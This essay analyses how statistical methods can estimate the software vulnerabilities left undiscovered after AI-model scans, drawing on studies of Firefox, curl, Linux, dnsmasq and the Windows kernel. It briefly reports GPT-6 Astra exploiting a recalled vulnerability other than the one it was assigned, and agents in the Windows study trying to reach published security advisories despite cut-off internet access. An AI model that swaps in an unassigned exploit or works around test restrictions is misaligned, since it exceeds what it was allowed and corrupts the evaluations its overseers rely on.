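Public records contain only the flaws people have found. Researchers can estimate how many others remain by comparing separate searches of the same code. If two searches find mostly the same flaws, there are probably few left, whereas a small overlap means each search has probably found only a small part of the total.

In May, Anthropic published a forecast based on Mythos Preview's scan of just over a thousand open-source projects. It expected about 3,900 serious or critical vulnerabilities to remain among the model's reports after specialists removed the false alarms, according to Elektroniktidningen's *Enklare AI-verktyg hittar samma buggar som Mythos*. This figure doesn't estimate how many vulnerabilities are left in the projects, because it excludes the flaws the model missed.

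### Two searches and their overlap

Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch, mark and release some fish, then later catch a second batch. If 40% of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about 40% of all the fish.

The same reasoning works for flaws. Suppose one search finds 60 flaws, another finds 50, and 20 of them are the same. The first search found 20 of the other search's 50, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the flaws in the code, the total is:

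60 × 50 / 20 = 150

The two searches found 90 distinct flaws between them, which leaves about 60 of the estimated 150. Because the searches overlapped so little, the estimate is sensitive to chance, and a 95% confidence interval for the total runs from about 110 to 185.

Both searches have to examine the same version of the code. If the maintainers fix the first 60 flaws before the other search starts, the overlap is zero and the formula cannot produce an estimate. Maintainers usually do fix flaws as they arrive, so the records of Firefox and curl are of little use for this method.

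OpenAI's October scan of the Linux kernel comes closer. Other people already knew about roughly 403 of the 948 flaws it found. Estimating the total would also require knowing how many flaws of this kind those people had found altogether, and that figure is missing. If they had found 500, the estimated total would be about 1,180, and if they had found 1,000, about 2,350. Either estimate would probably be too low, because many of the other searchers used similar AI tools and would have tended to find the same flaws.

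### Easy flaws distort the estimate

Capture-recapture assumes that a flaw found in one search is no more likely than other flaws to be found in a second search. This assumption fails when some flaws are easier to find than others. Both searches then find most of the easy flaws, which makes the overlap large, and miss most of the hard ones.

The invented codebase with 300 vulnerabilities shows how large the error can be. On the original code, model A finds 70 vulnerabilities and the better model B finds 145, with 59 expected to be found by both. The formula then estimates a total of about 172. Model C, the best of the three, finds 195, including 122 that B also finds. Using B and C raises the estimate to about 232, still below the actual 300.

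Both estimates, 172 from the older, weaker models and 232 from the newer ones, fall well short of 300. The code had not changed, but the newer models had reached flaws that the older ones could hardly find. Maintainers who repeated the exercise with each generation of models might wrongly conclude from the rising estimate that their code was getting worse.

### Rare finds as a guide to unseen ones

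With more than two searches, the flaws that only one search found can help estimate how many remain. Böhme's comparison of bugs with insect species uses this idea. He treats each test input as a caught insect and the behaviour it triggers, such as a particular memory error, as its species. He hypothesises that the rare species in the sample are evidence about those still missing. If a tester has seen every known error hundreds of times, the fuzzer can probably find few others, but if many errors have turned up only once, there are probably more to find.

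The Good-Turing estimator turns this into a number. The statistician I. J. Good developed it from an idea of Alan Turing's:

chance that the next find is new ≈ f₁ / n

Here f₁ is the number of flaws found exactly once, and n is the number of finds so far, including repeats. To see why this works, suppose we remove each find in turn and check whether it would have been new given all the others. It would have been new only if its flaw was found once, so the share of such finds is f₁ / n.

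A complete scan can find several flaws, so the number of new flaws expected from one more scan is f₁ divided by the number of scans already run. In the experiment on the image library Pillow, 55 suspected flaws appeared in only one of ten runs with the same model, so an eleventh run should add about five or six. When Galea Curmi and Wilde ran 24 models on Conduit, 38 of the confirmed flaws were found by only one model, so a similar 25th model should add only one or two to the 265 already known.

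Conduit may have many more flaws. All 24 models read roughly the same 150 files without running the code, so the calculation covers only what a similar model could find by the same method. Böhme distinguishes a fuzzer's effectiveness, the number of species it can reach, from its efficiency, the number it discovers per input.

To estimate the total number of flaws, ecologists often use a formula by the statistician Anne Chao. For m separate searches it is:

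estimated total = D + (m − 1)/m × f₁² / (2 × f₂)

D is the number of distinct flaws found so far, f₁ is the number that exactly one search found, and f₂ is the number that exactly two found. The part after the plus sign estimates how many flaws every search missed. This estimate is correct on average if all flaws are equally easy to find. If some are harder to find than others, the true number of missed flaws will tend to be higher than the estimate, so ecologists treat the result as a lower bound.

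Böhme tested estimators of this kind by running the fuzzer AFL on six programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimators' errors shrank as AFL generated more inputs, even though AFL builds new inputs from earlier ones that looked promising instead of sampling at random. But a fuzzer supplies millions of samples, while comparisons of AI models usually have only a few.

### Echo's three models

In November 2026, the software security company Echo compared Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 by having each search the same two Java libraries and one JavaScript package once, using Echo's own harness. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws* reports the results.

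Together they reported 121 distinct potential issues. One model alone reported 100 of them, two models reported 20, and all three reported just one. Chao's formula gives:

121 + (2/3) × 100² / (2 × 20) ≈ 288

By this estimate, there are about 167 issues that none of the three models found. The usual 95% interval for the total is wide, from about 210 to 420, and it accounts only for random variation. A fourth model of similar ability would be expected to find about 33 more issues.

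To illustrate the formula, suppose the code contains 288 issues and each of three models has a one in six chance of finding any given issue. On average, 167 issues are found by no model, 100 by exactly one, 20 by two, and one or two by all three. Echo's results fit this pattern closely. That is a little surprising, because real flaws differ in difficulty and one might expect all three models to report more of the same easy ones. One possible reason is that many of the issues reported by only one model were not real.

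Echo's checks leave this possibility open. The nine runs produced 446 initial findings, which a cleanup reduced to 152. Echo tested only those rated high or critical, which numbered 55 after it set aside duplicates. An automatic test confirmed 42 of them, but some of the 42 may be the same bug credited to two models, so at least 79 of the 121 issues never passed a test. Echo also said that its tests did not replace confirmation by the projects' maintainers.

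About 24% of the tested findings failed. If 30 of the 100 single finds were false, 91 issues would remain and the estimate would fall to about 173:

91 + (2/3) × 70² / (2 × 20) ≈ 173

Removing 30 false reports would roughly halve the estimated number of missed issues, from 167 to 82, because the formula squares the number of issues found only once.

Matching errors have a similar effect. Two models may describe the same flaw in different words, or point to different lines of code, so it counts as two single finds. Correcting ten such errors would give 80 single finds and 30 shared ones, and lower the estimated total to about 182.

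A model may also detect a problem but not classify it as a vulnerability. GLM-5.3 rated one flaw in the JavaScript package critical and Mythos 5.1 rated it high, but Sol classified it as documented behaviour. How much the models' findings overlap depends on whether Sol counts as having found that flaw.

| Source of error | Effect on the estimated total |
|---|---|
| Some flaws are easier for every model | Too low |
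| All models miss the same kind of flaw | Too low |
| Different flaws count as one | Too low |
| One flaw counts as several | Too high |
| Some single finds are false | Too high |
| Models specialise in different kinds of flaw | Too high |
| Models search different parts of the code | Too high |

Echo's results show signs that models specialise. Sol made six of the seven findings that passed the test on one Java library. On the other library, GLM-5.3 made six that the other two models missed. With one run per model, this could be luck. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) reports the same pattern in the company's own scans, where each model found a different share of the bugs.

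Models can appear to specialise in different kinds of flaw just because they searched different code. The security company SRLabs listed 53 categories of flaw that four models had reported in two codebases, and only two of those categories appeared in all four models' reports. But one model had searched only one of the codebases, and SRLabs had not checked whether the reported flaws were real.

Snyk, which sells a code scanner, ran several models five times each and compared their reports with those of its own conventional scanner. The models made 161 distinct reports that the scanner had not, and 80 of these appeared in only one of the five runs. Such a report could be either a random mistake or a hard flaw that the model found by luck, but Chao's formula counts every one as a real flaw.

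Shared blind spots are harder to measure because they don't appear in the data. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, warned that AI agents working together "converge far too easily" and can repeat one mistake many times. If several models have learned from the same public examples, they could all miss a whole type of flaw, and none of these formulas would count it.

Some errors raise the estimate of 288 issues in Echo's projects and others lower it, and nobody knows which are larger. The estimate should not be read as 288 vulnerabilities. The low overlap is still good evidence that one run with one model misses many issues. Echo has a commercial interest in the subject, but its result agrees with the repeated runs on Conduit and in HoF-Bench.

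### What an empty scan shows

Suppose each scan has a chance q of finding at least one new flaw. The chance that n independent scans all find nothing is (1 − q)ⁿ. If q were so high that this would happen less than 5% of the time, we could reject that value of q with 95% confidence. The highest value we cannot reject is therefore:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large

| Empty scans in a row | Highest plausible chance that the next scan finds something |
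|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |

After one scan finds nothing, the chance that the next will find a flaw could plausibly still be as high as 95%. After three empty scans, it could be as high as 63%, so it is not very surprising that AISLE found flaws in curl after three other tools had reported nothing. The table's figures also apply only if the next scan is similar to the earlier ones, and AISLE's was not.

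Software researchers have long disagreed about what it means when a fuzzer finds nothing. Hamlet and Taylor argued that it gives no confidence that the program is free of flaws, however long the fuzzer runs. Böhme accepts that it proves nothing about flaws the fuzzer can't reach, but argues that it puts an upper limit on the chance that the same fuzzer will find something if it continues. In his example, a client wants this chance to be below one in 100 million per input. By the 3/n rule, where n is the number of inputs tried without a find, that takes about 300 million inputs, or three and a half days at a thousand inputs a second.

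AI scans cannot supply numbers like these. Anthropic's runs on OpenBSD cost about $20 each, so 300 million of them would cost $6 billion. One agent run accomplishes far more than one random input, but any assurance from AI scans has to be based on only dozens or thousands of runs.

Those runs also need to be independent. If a model can't detect a certain kind of flaw, a hundred scans that find nothing provide no more evidence about flaws of that kind than one does. A program can also have many flaws left even if scans rarely find any. If it has 500 flaws and a scan has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding each, about 95% of scans will find none.

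### Four of six flaws in dnsmasq

Dnsmasq is a small program that many home routers use to look up internet addresses. In May 2026, its maintainer, Simon Kelley, announced six vulnerabilities. The credits in Openwall (2026) name five people. Four independently reported the same flaw, two reported another, and the remaining four flaws each had a single finder.

One of the researchers had reported five of the six flaws. The other four people had reported three between them, two of which the first researcher had also reported. Capture-recapture gives an estimated total of 5 × 3 / 2, or seven to eight flaws. Chao's formula, which treats each of the five people as a separate search, gives about 12. The gap between the estimates shows that such small counts are weak evidence for the total. The credits also omit anyone who searched and found nothing, and probably many people who found these flaws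 but did not report them.

Kelley thought the flaws were easy to find. In a message to the dnsmasq mailing list, reproduced in CIRCL's *Security* (2026), he wrote that well-meaning people had found them so many times that attackers must have found them too. He saw little point in keeping such flaws secret for long, and no sign that the "tsunami of AI-generated bug reports" would end.

OpenAI's tool Codex had flagged patterns matching four of the six dnsmasq flaws before they received CVEs and fixes, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with Patch the Planet and full GPT-5.5-Cyber release* (2026). This resembles a capture-recapture estimate, with the flaws that people reported as the marked sample. Codex caught 67% of them, with a 95% interval of about 30% to 90%. If it caught the same share of all flaws in dnsmasq, the total would be between 1.1 and 3.3 times the number Codex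 had found.

The total is probably near the top of that range or above it, because people were able to find all six flaws. OpenAI also chose to publicise this case, and a matching pattern is weaker evidence than a reproduced flaw. The Hacker News reports six vulnerabilities but gives only four identifiers. If those are the four that Codex flagged, it missed the flaw that four different people had found, so flaws that are easy for people are not always easy for a model.

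The May scan of curl did much worse by the same measure. Mythos Preview found one of at least 21 vulnerabilities that curl's team later confirmed in the code, about 5%, with an interval of roughly 1% to 23%. The share a scan misses evidently varies widely with the program and the set-up, so we cannot use one project's detection rate to estimate how many vulnerabilities another has.

### Mozilla's argument that flaws can run out

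When Mozilla announced its 271 Firefox fixes in April, it wrote that "the defects are finite" and that it would soon be possible to find them all. The first claim is hard to dispute, since Firefox contains a limited amount of code. But the flaws will run out only if searchers can find every one, and do so faster than programmers add new ones.

Mozilla argued that the remaining vulnerabilities can be found because Mythos Preview was as capable as the best human researchers. Its engineers had seen no type or complexity of vulnerability that only people could find, and no flaw that a human expert could not have found. They therefore doubted predictions that future models would uncover entirely new forms of vulnerability. Firefox's developers designed it in separate parts so that they could reason about each one, which limits how complicated its flaws can be.

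An attacker needs only one flaw and can spend months looking for it, while defenders have to protect all the code. If machines can find every flaw that an expert can, finding those flaws becomes practical for defenders too, and a long search gives attackers less of an advantage.

Stenberg has similarly observed that AI tools find new examples in curl of kinds of error that developers already know. This supports Mozilla's view to some extent, because if nearly all kinds of error are known, searchers only have to check all of the code for them.

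However, language models learn largely from human writing, so they are likely to find familiar kinds of flaw first. The known flaws also exclude any that neither people nor models can find. Even when a kind of flaw is familiar, recognising it is much easier than finding every example. In November, OpenAI reported that a newer model had found 81 more vulnerabilities in Firefox, and ITPro reported that all of them were high-severity.

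New attack techniques can also make a harmless bug exploitable, so the number of vulnerabilities can grow even if the code doesn't change. According to Help Net Security, a sample of 166 exploits from OpenAI's October kernel scan used ten techniques that were new to both OpenAI's researchers and the outside experts they consulted. These were new ways to exploit flaws, not new kinds of flaw, but they weaken the assumption that the number of vulnerabilities is fixed.

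OpenAI's prediction is close to Mozilla's. It expects that frontier models will probably be able to find all of a project's vulnerabilities within a few years, according to a quote in Cybernews' *OpenAI’s agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars*. OpenAI sells such models, and its forecast doesn't include an estimate of how many attempts a complete search would need.

The security researcher Jonathan Spring found little support for the common assumption that the number of undiscovered vulnerabilities is small enough to manage. His argument, in *An analysis of how many undiscovered vulnerabilities remain in information systems* (2023), draws on the theory of computing. He recommended spending on fast distribution of fixes and on systems that can withstand attacks, rather than counting on finding every flaw.

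Rice's theorem, a well-known result in that theory, shows that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether the program ever behaves in a given way, such as revealing a password. But the theorem does not rule out a complete search of one particular program. Mozilla's argument depends on Firefox being much easier to understand than an arbitrary program, while Spring was writing about information systems in general. Both could be right if a few well-designed and well-funded programs come close to running out of flaws while most software does not.

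### New code and the life of a flaw

The stock is unlikely to reach zero in a program that programmers keep changing. When the stock is steady, it equals the number of new flaws per week multiplied by the average number of weeks a flaw survives. In the invented example with ten new flaws a week, the stock settled at 500 because flaws survived for 50 weeks on average. If each flaw survived for one week, the stock would be about ten.

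OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the company's researchers found five exploitable flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and that Google fixed three of them within days of their introduction. Other flaws in Chrome and OpenBSD had survived for 13 and 27 years. If models reliably caught most new flaws within days, a project could keep adding code and still have very few flaws at any time. Three examples are too few to show that this is already happening, and the flaws that nobody caught are missing from the record.

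Fixes can also introduce vulnerabilities, but this alone would not stop the total from shrinking. If one fix in twenty created a new vulnerability, reducing the total by 1,000 would take about 1,053 fixes. If one in four did, it would take about 1,333.

A more common difficulty may be that a fix repairs one mistake and leaves similar ones elsewhere. The security company Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, built a system that extracts patterns from published vulnerabilities and searches other code for related flaws. Trail of Bits found the models especially good at this, and the search uncovered many more issues. As with curl, each known flaw can help people find others, which raises the number of findings for a while but reduces the number of remaining flaws faster.

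### Code written by AI

AI also increases the amount of new code. Veracode, which sells code-scanning tools, tested 18 models on programming tasks prone to four common kinds of flaw. TechRadar's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* reports that the share of insecure answers fell from 44% to 38% in October 2026, the first clear improvement in more than a year of testing. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol had the lowest share, at 27%.

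A drop from 44% to 38% would offset about 16% more code. If AI raises output by more than that, the number of new flaws still grows. Most of the improvement came from one kind of flaw that a model can avoid by following a familiar pattern. The models made little progress on flaws that they can avoid only by following data through several functions.

Complete programs written by AI contain many flaws as well. Secure Code Warrior (2026), which sells security training for developers, examined 1,760 codebases from sixteen models and reported an average of 15 confirmed vulnerabilities per codebase. The security company Theori had AI agents build 28 applications, then scanned them with its own product. Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* (2026) reports that Theori reduced 8,827 detections to 434 confirmed flaws, also about 15 per application. The similarity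 may be a coincidence, since the programs probably differed in size. Neither figure shows that AI writes less secure code than people do. Testing that would require giving both the same tasks.

Theori found very few of the classic mistakes that security tutorials warn about, such as letting a visitor's input run as a database command, though it had expected many. The most common problem, at 21% of findings, was code that lets someone overload the service. Recognising it requires knowing how much traffic the service should handle, which is often not written in the code.

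Access-control flaws, which let users reach data they should not see, made up 11% of the findings in the small applications and 28% in a large one. Checking who owns a single record is easy, but it is hard to apply the same rule correctly in hundreds of places. Andrew Wesie, Theori's chief technology officer, said models still struggle with flaws that require an understanding of the whole system.

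If he is right, the models tend to add the kinds of flaw that they are poor at finding. The easy flaws could then run out while the total number grows. Mozilla raised a related concern in a footnote to its April announcement. If AI writes so much of a program that people can no longer understand it, the program's flaws may become more complex at least as fast as the models get better at finding them.

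### Flaws that no current tool detects

In *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, Semgrep, another seller of code scanners, tested models on a set of access-control flaws it already knew about. Claude Opus 5 found 38.2% of the flaws and Mythos found 13.9%. GPT-5.6 Luna, a much cheaper model, found 34.5%. The best model missed more than 60%, although combining the results of several models or repeated runs would presumably have found more.

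Semgrep could measure this because it had a list of the flaws. Without one, a team would have to rely on the overlap between what different searchers find, which can be badly misleading when the searchers all share a weakness. A few years ago, someone comparing several fuzzers on FFmpeg could have found that they agreed on nearly everything and concluded that few flaws were left. That estimate would have left out the 16-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview later found.

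## What measurement would tell a plateau from a rise?

People who argue about AI vulnerability discovery often quote public totals because anyone can look them up. The totals rose steeply in 2026, but they count only published vulnerabilities, which can differ greatly from what a model can find.

### Public totals

Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 5,045 newly disclosed CVEs in January 2026, 10,477 in July and 10,740 in August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) also gives the January and August figures. Monthly disclosures more than doubled between January and August but grew by only 2.5% between July and August, so the same series could support an argument for a rise or for a plateau.

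The research group Epoch AI tracks a narrower count: the high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities published by 21 well-known organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Mozilla. Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, the most these organisations had published in a month was about 490. They published about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. These counts can change because organisations revise severity ratings after publication, and Epoch AI had earlier put the pre-April record at about 440.

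In *AI Vulnerability Finding*, a post on his security blog, Schneier (2026) approvingly quotes a bolder claim from a comment on X but adds no data. According to the comment, the previous month accounted for 3% of all "critical" software bugs ever recorded, and the year would add about 100,000 bugs of all kinds, or 26%, to the all-time total.

The figure of 100,000 is plausible. The US survey of the field counted 89,749 CVE records from January to October, and at that pace the year would end with about 108,000. The 3% is harder to check, because the comment doesn't define "critical" or name its data. It is also a poor measure of a trend, because each month's share of the all-time total would shrink even if people found the same number of bugs every month.

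### What moves the totals besides the models

More people are searching for vulnerabilities, and Epoch AI accepts that this may explain part of the rise. Some of them have access to models that others don't, so disclosures can also jump when a company opens an existing model to more users.

Publication lags behind discovery, sometimes by months. Epoch AI cites Anthropic's claim that Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software, had identified more than 10,000 high and critical vulnerabilities. That is about four times as many as the 21 organisations published in July. Some flaws are never published. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports that large cloud providers often fix flaws on their own servers without requesting a CVE.

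Maintainers can also assess only a limited number of reports. As with Mozilla's fixes, a team working at full capacity will confirm about the same number of flaws each week no matter how many reports arrive. To outsiders, discovery will seem to have levelled off even as the backlog of unassessed reports grows.

Numbering rules also distort the totals. Google's analysts warn that automatic assignment of CVEs can inflate the totals, citing the Linux kernel, which had about 5,000 CVEs between January 2025 and August 2026 (IlSoftware.it's *L'AI sta raddoppiando le falle software scoperte*). Mozilla's change to its own numbering in autumn will have raised the totals too.

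Counting only serious flaws doesn't remove these problems. The number that Google's analysts rate as high-risk rose from 131 in January to 350 in August. They attribute the increase to a wider range of affected vendors and to vendors publishing flaws in batches, neither of which measures how well a model searches.

### A controlled comparison

Simecek and colleagues distinguish a census, which counts the flaws AI systems find in the wild, from a benchmark, which tests whether a scanner can find a fixed set of known flaws. To tell a plateau from a rise, researchers need to combine the two by searching for unknown flaws, as in a census, in code that stays the same, as in a benchmark.

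The closest published example is *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), in which University of Illinois researchers had seven models search 12 components of the Windows kernel. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, so the agents worked on the compiled program with a debugger and a disassembler, which turns machine code into a more readable form. The researchers named the component and asked for every distinct crash, but gave no hint of where in it to look.

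The measurement should test every model on the same version of the code. Kim and colleagues did this with a version of Windows from 9 December 2025. They also cut off internet access so that no agent could look up a published fix. Some agents tried to reach Microsoft's security advisories and could not connect.

The old and new models need to run in the same harness, with the same tools and instructions, and each run must start without any record of earlier ones. DeepSec, the scanner in the Conduit study, compares new findings with stored ones by type and title. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) reports that if someone has marked a flaw as fixed and a later change brings it back, DeepSec doesn't count it. Another scanner, OpenAnt, has an optional limit that drops low-priority code without notifying the operator. Either behaviour could make a second scan's count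 too low.

**Tests should vary the budget.** Kim and colleagues gave each model three million output tokens per component, and recorded its findings after one, two and three million. Tokens are the small pieces of text a model produces, including its reasoning. Changing prices weaken OpenAI's comparison of its two kernel scans, and counting tokens avoids that problem. However, a large model needs more computing per token than a small one, so a fair report would give both tokens and cost.

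**The measurement should repeat every run.** Wu and colleagues calculated that three of the ten runs on the Pillow library together found 76% of what all ten found, and five found 86%. Repeats matter most for flaws that nobody knew about. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), 85% of the known flaws that a model found at least once turned up in all five of its runs, compared with 14% of its other reports, though some of those were probably false.

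Detecting a small improvement takes many repeated runs. Kim and colleagues ran GPT-6 Sol three times with each of three disassemblers. It averaged 70 flaws with one and 85 and 87 with the others, but the 95% intervals for both gains were consistent with no improvement. Three runs over 12 components were too few to establish an improvement of about a fifth, though they would be enough to detect a large one, such as a doubling.

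**Findings should be confirmed before they are counted.** Kim and colleagues replayed each reported crash on four fresh machines, and 62 of the 248 flaws they accepted caused a crash in only one to three of the replays. Counting unconfirmed reports would have hidden a sharp decline for the model Grok 4.7. It submitted 18, 12 and 12 reports in three successive blocks of a million tokens, but these contained only 18, 6 and 1 new flaws.

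Maintainers should then judge at least a sample of the reports without knowing which model produced each one. Otherwise, someone who thinks a model is overrated may judge its reports more harshly. Rewriting all reports in one format would hide most clues to the model's identity. Simecek and colleagues concealed the model's identity from their judge, but the judge was a language model. Kim and colleagues also used a language model as judge. They chose GPT-6 Sol, which had found the most flaws, and checked it against cases with known answers. Claude Opus 5 gave nearly identical verdicts on those cases.

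The measurement should merge reports that share a root cause. Kim and colleagues, and OpenAI in its October kernel scan, counted reports as one flaw if a single fix would resolve them all. A common shortcut, grouping crashes by the chain of functions running at the time, produced 20 groups from ten known flaws.

**Studies should publish the searches that find nothing.** In the Windows study, 35 of the 84 searches found nothing, although each of the 12 components had a flaw that at least one model found. In the licensing component, six of the seven models found none. Readers would overestimate the models if they saw only the successes, or the security of Windows if they saw only the failures.

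### Four scans instead of two

An operator usually scans the original code with the old model and today's code with the new one. Scanning today's code with the old model and the original code with the new one as well would show why the results differ.

In the invented codebase with 300 flaws, for example, "today's code" is the code after the maintainers have fixed the flaws that models A and B found.

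| Expected findings | Original code | Today's code |
|---|---|---|
| Model B (old) | 145 | 31 |
| Model C (new) | 195 | 64 |

C finds more flaws than B on both versions of the code, 34% more on the original and twice as many on today's, where the remaining flaws are harder to find. If C were no better than B, the two counts in each column would be equal. B's count drops by 79% between the two versions, so today's code has far fewer flaws that B can find. An operator who ran only B on the original code and C on today's would therefore see a fall from 145 to 64 and might wrongly conclude that models had stopped improving.

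The original code gives larger counts, so chance matters less, but the new model may have learned about some of the code's flaws from fixes published since. Today's code avoids this problem if its flaws are unpublished, but it may yield too few findings for a reliable comparison.

A drop in the old model's count can also have causes other than depletion. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) kept conventional static analysis tools the same and tested them on C and C++ code spanning a decade. In some projects, the later flaws took a form that the tools' rules did not cover. In others, including OpenBSD, problems such as failed builds kept the tools from analysing the relevant code. Operators could check for this by planting the same few flaws in the original code and in today's. If the old model finds them only in the original code, something other than depletion has changed.

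The old model must also still be available. Companies withdraw older models from service, so they would need to run the comparison before doing so. Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model and run it later.

### What each explanation predicts

Four explanations for a falling count predict different results. A harness limit means the software around the model keeps it from reaching or reporting flaws it could otherwise find. A triage limit means maintainers cannot assess reports as fast as they arrive. The depletion column shows the results expected if models are still improving.

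| Test | Depletion | Capability ceiling | Harness limit | Triage limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models on the original code | New model finds more | New model finds no more | Both miss the same unsearched code | New model reproduces more flaws, maintainers accept no more |
| Old model on today's code | Finds far fewer than before | Finds far fewer than before | Finds fewer in the code it reaches | Finds almost as many, because few fixes have arrived |
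| Larger budget on today's code | Each new flaw costs more than it used to | Both models stop at about the same flaws | Both stop early, with code still unsearched | Queue of reports grows |
| Better harness, same model | Few extra flaws | Few extra flaws | Many extra flaws | More reports, no more accepted |
| New planted flaws | New model finds more than the old one | Both miss the same ones | Both find them once given the right file | Both find them |

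Comparing the two models on the same code can therefore separate depletion from a ceiling, but rerunning only the old model on today's code can't, because it would find fewer vulnerabilities in both cases. Real projects will probably have a mixture of causes, so their results would fall between those in the columns.

Logs of which code a model opened help to distinguish a harness limit from a weak model. In the Windows study, the models together found flaws in 154 functions, which are small named units of a program. GLM 5.3 opened at least 113 of these functions but reported flaws in only 13. Claude Opus 5 opened fewer, at least 90, but reported flaws in 52. GLM's low count therefore came mostly from missing flaws in code it had opened.

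### Findings against spending

Plotting findings against spending gives a further check, because a single total conceals whether the search was still productive when it ended. Kim and colleagues recorded how many new flaws each model found per million tokens spent on each component:

| Model | First million | Second million | Third million |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 51 | 22 | 43 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18 | 6 | 1 |
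| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 10 | 7 | 2 |

Grok's results alone would have suggested that these parts of Windows had almost no flaws left, but GPT-6 Sol found 43 in the same code during the same third million. Its count had fallen by more than half in the second million, so anyone who ended the test then might have expected GPT-6 Sol to stop finding flaws too.

The gap between models also depends on the token budget. GPT-6 Sol had found 2.8 times as many flaws as Grok after one million tokens and 4.6 times as many after three million. Two models can look similar in a short scan because both are still finding easy flaws. Most of these counts come from one run per component, so the exact shape of each curve is uncertain.

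### When did each flaw enter the code?

The number of flaws found in a project can hold steady while its old flaws run out, because new code brings new flaws. Suppose a scan in April finds 100 flaws and another in October finds 90. If 60 of the October flaws entered the code after April, only 30 were there for the April scan to find.

Programmers can often date a flaw from the project's history. They can also run the input that triggers it on older and older versions until the flaw no longer appears. The second method dates the vulnerability rather than the original mistake, which matters in cases like the FFmpeg flaw, where the two were seven years apart.

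Flaws older than the previous scan are the most informative, because that scan could have found them but didn't. Anthropic says many of the flaws Mythos Preview found were ten or twenty years old. New code can't explain those discoveries, but a larger budget or a different harness could.

### Planted flaws and published fixes

When researchers plant flaws in software, they know exactly which ones a model missed, and the answers are unpublished. Galea Curmi and Wilde describe two precedents. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found most of the planted bugs and 18 real vulnerabilities. In ZeroDayBench, a newer test, models have to find and patch 22 new critical flaws.

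However, the person who plants the flaws decides how hard they are to find. They may be easier to spot than natural ones, for instance because they serve no purpose in the surrounding code. If a language model writes them, they may also be kinds that language models already recognise. Planted flaws are therefore better for comparing two models, or for checking that a harness works, than for estimating how many natural flaws a model would find.

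Natural flaws have the opposite problem, because a model may recall a published one. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit its assigned vulnerability in one of OpenAI's tests, recalled a different one and used that.

To deal with this, Kim and colleagues compared the date of the Windows update containing each fix with the model's training cutoff, or with its release date if the cutoff was unknown. Only 27 of the 248 findings (11%) could have come from a public update. Removing them changed the order of just two models.

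The later updates also provided a partial list of the vulnerabilities in the December version, because Microsoft fixed 228 of them from January to September 2026. The seven models' findings matched only 58 of these, about a quarter. Microsoft released 171 of the 228 fixes after the latest published training cutoff, so the models could not have memorized most of the list. Anyone can build a similar list by saving a copy of a program today and recording which of its vulnerabilities are fixed later, although the list will include only flaws that someone finds.

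### What it would cost

The 84 Windows searches cost about $26,000. A search with GPT-6 Sol cost about $360 on average, and one with Claude Opus 5 about $816. Testing two models on two versions of 12 components, with five repeats, would take 240 searches and cost between $86,000 and $196,000 at those prices.

A kernel study would cost more, roughly $525,000, but that is less than half the price of OpenAI's October scan. Without exploit writing, which a study of discovery doesn't need, the October scan would have cost about $437,000. Scanning a random tenth of the targets would therefore cost about $44,000 and should give around 170 reproduced findings before merging. The study would scan that sample three times for each of the four combinations of model and code.

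Maintainers' time may be harder to get than money. Curl's team spent several hours on the five vulnerabilities claimed in the May report, so a study with hundreds of findings could ask maintainers to judge only a random sample.

### Scoring the evidence

The table compares this design with the main results for Firefox (Anthropic's search and Mozilla's April work), curl (the May and November scans) and Linux (OpenAI's two scans). It also includes the Windows study for comparison.

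| Part of the design | Firefox | curl | Linux | Windows study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models search the same code | No | No | No | Yes |
| An older and a newer model from one company | Yes | Newer model undisclosed | Yes | No, mostly rival models |
| Old model runs again on later code | No | No | No | No |
| Same harness | No | Unknown | Apparently | Same tools, different runners |
| Several budgets per model | Not published | Not published | No | Yes |
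| Repeated runs | Not published | Not published | Not published | For one model |
| A test reproduces each flaw | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Maintainers judge without knowing the source | No, they knew | No, they knew | No, they knew | No maintainers took part |
| Empty results | No counts | Yes, in August | Not published | Yes |
| Cost | Not published | Not published | Yes | Yes |
| Age of the flaws | Partly | Yes | Not published | Not published |

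Of the three, the Linux scans come closest to a controlled comparison of models, while curl has the best public record of failures and of when flaws entered the code. None of the three includes a second run of the old model.

Other researchers have carried out parts of the design. The Conduit study and Irregular's FrontierCyber test compared older and newer models on unchanged targets, though Irregular counted objectives reached instead of distinct flaws. Neither study repeated the test on a later version of the code.

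Kim and colleagues, who had a grant from OpenAI, built their system so it can switch to a newer version of Windows. They have already replayed their crashes on the September 2026 version, which is nine months newer than the one they searched, and 146 distinct flaws could still be triggered. Repeating the search on that version with the same models would supply the missing comparison over time.
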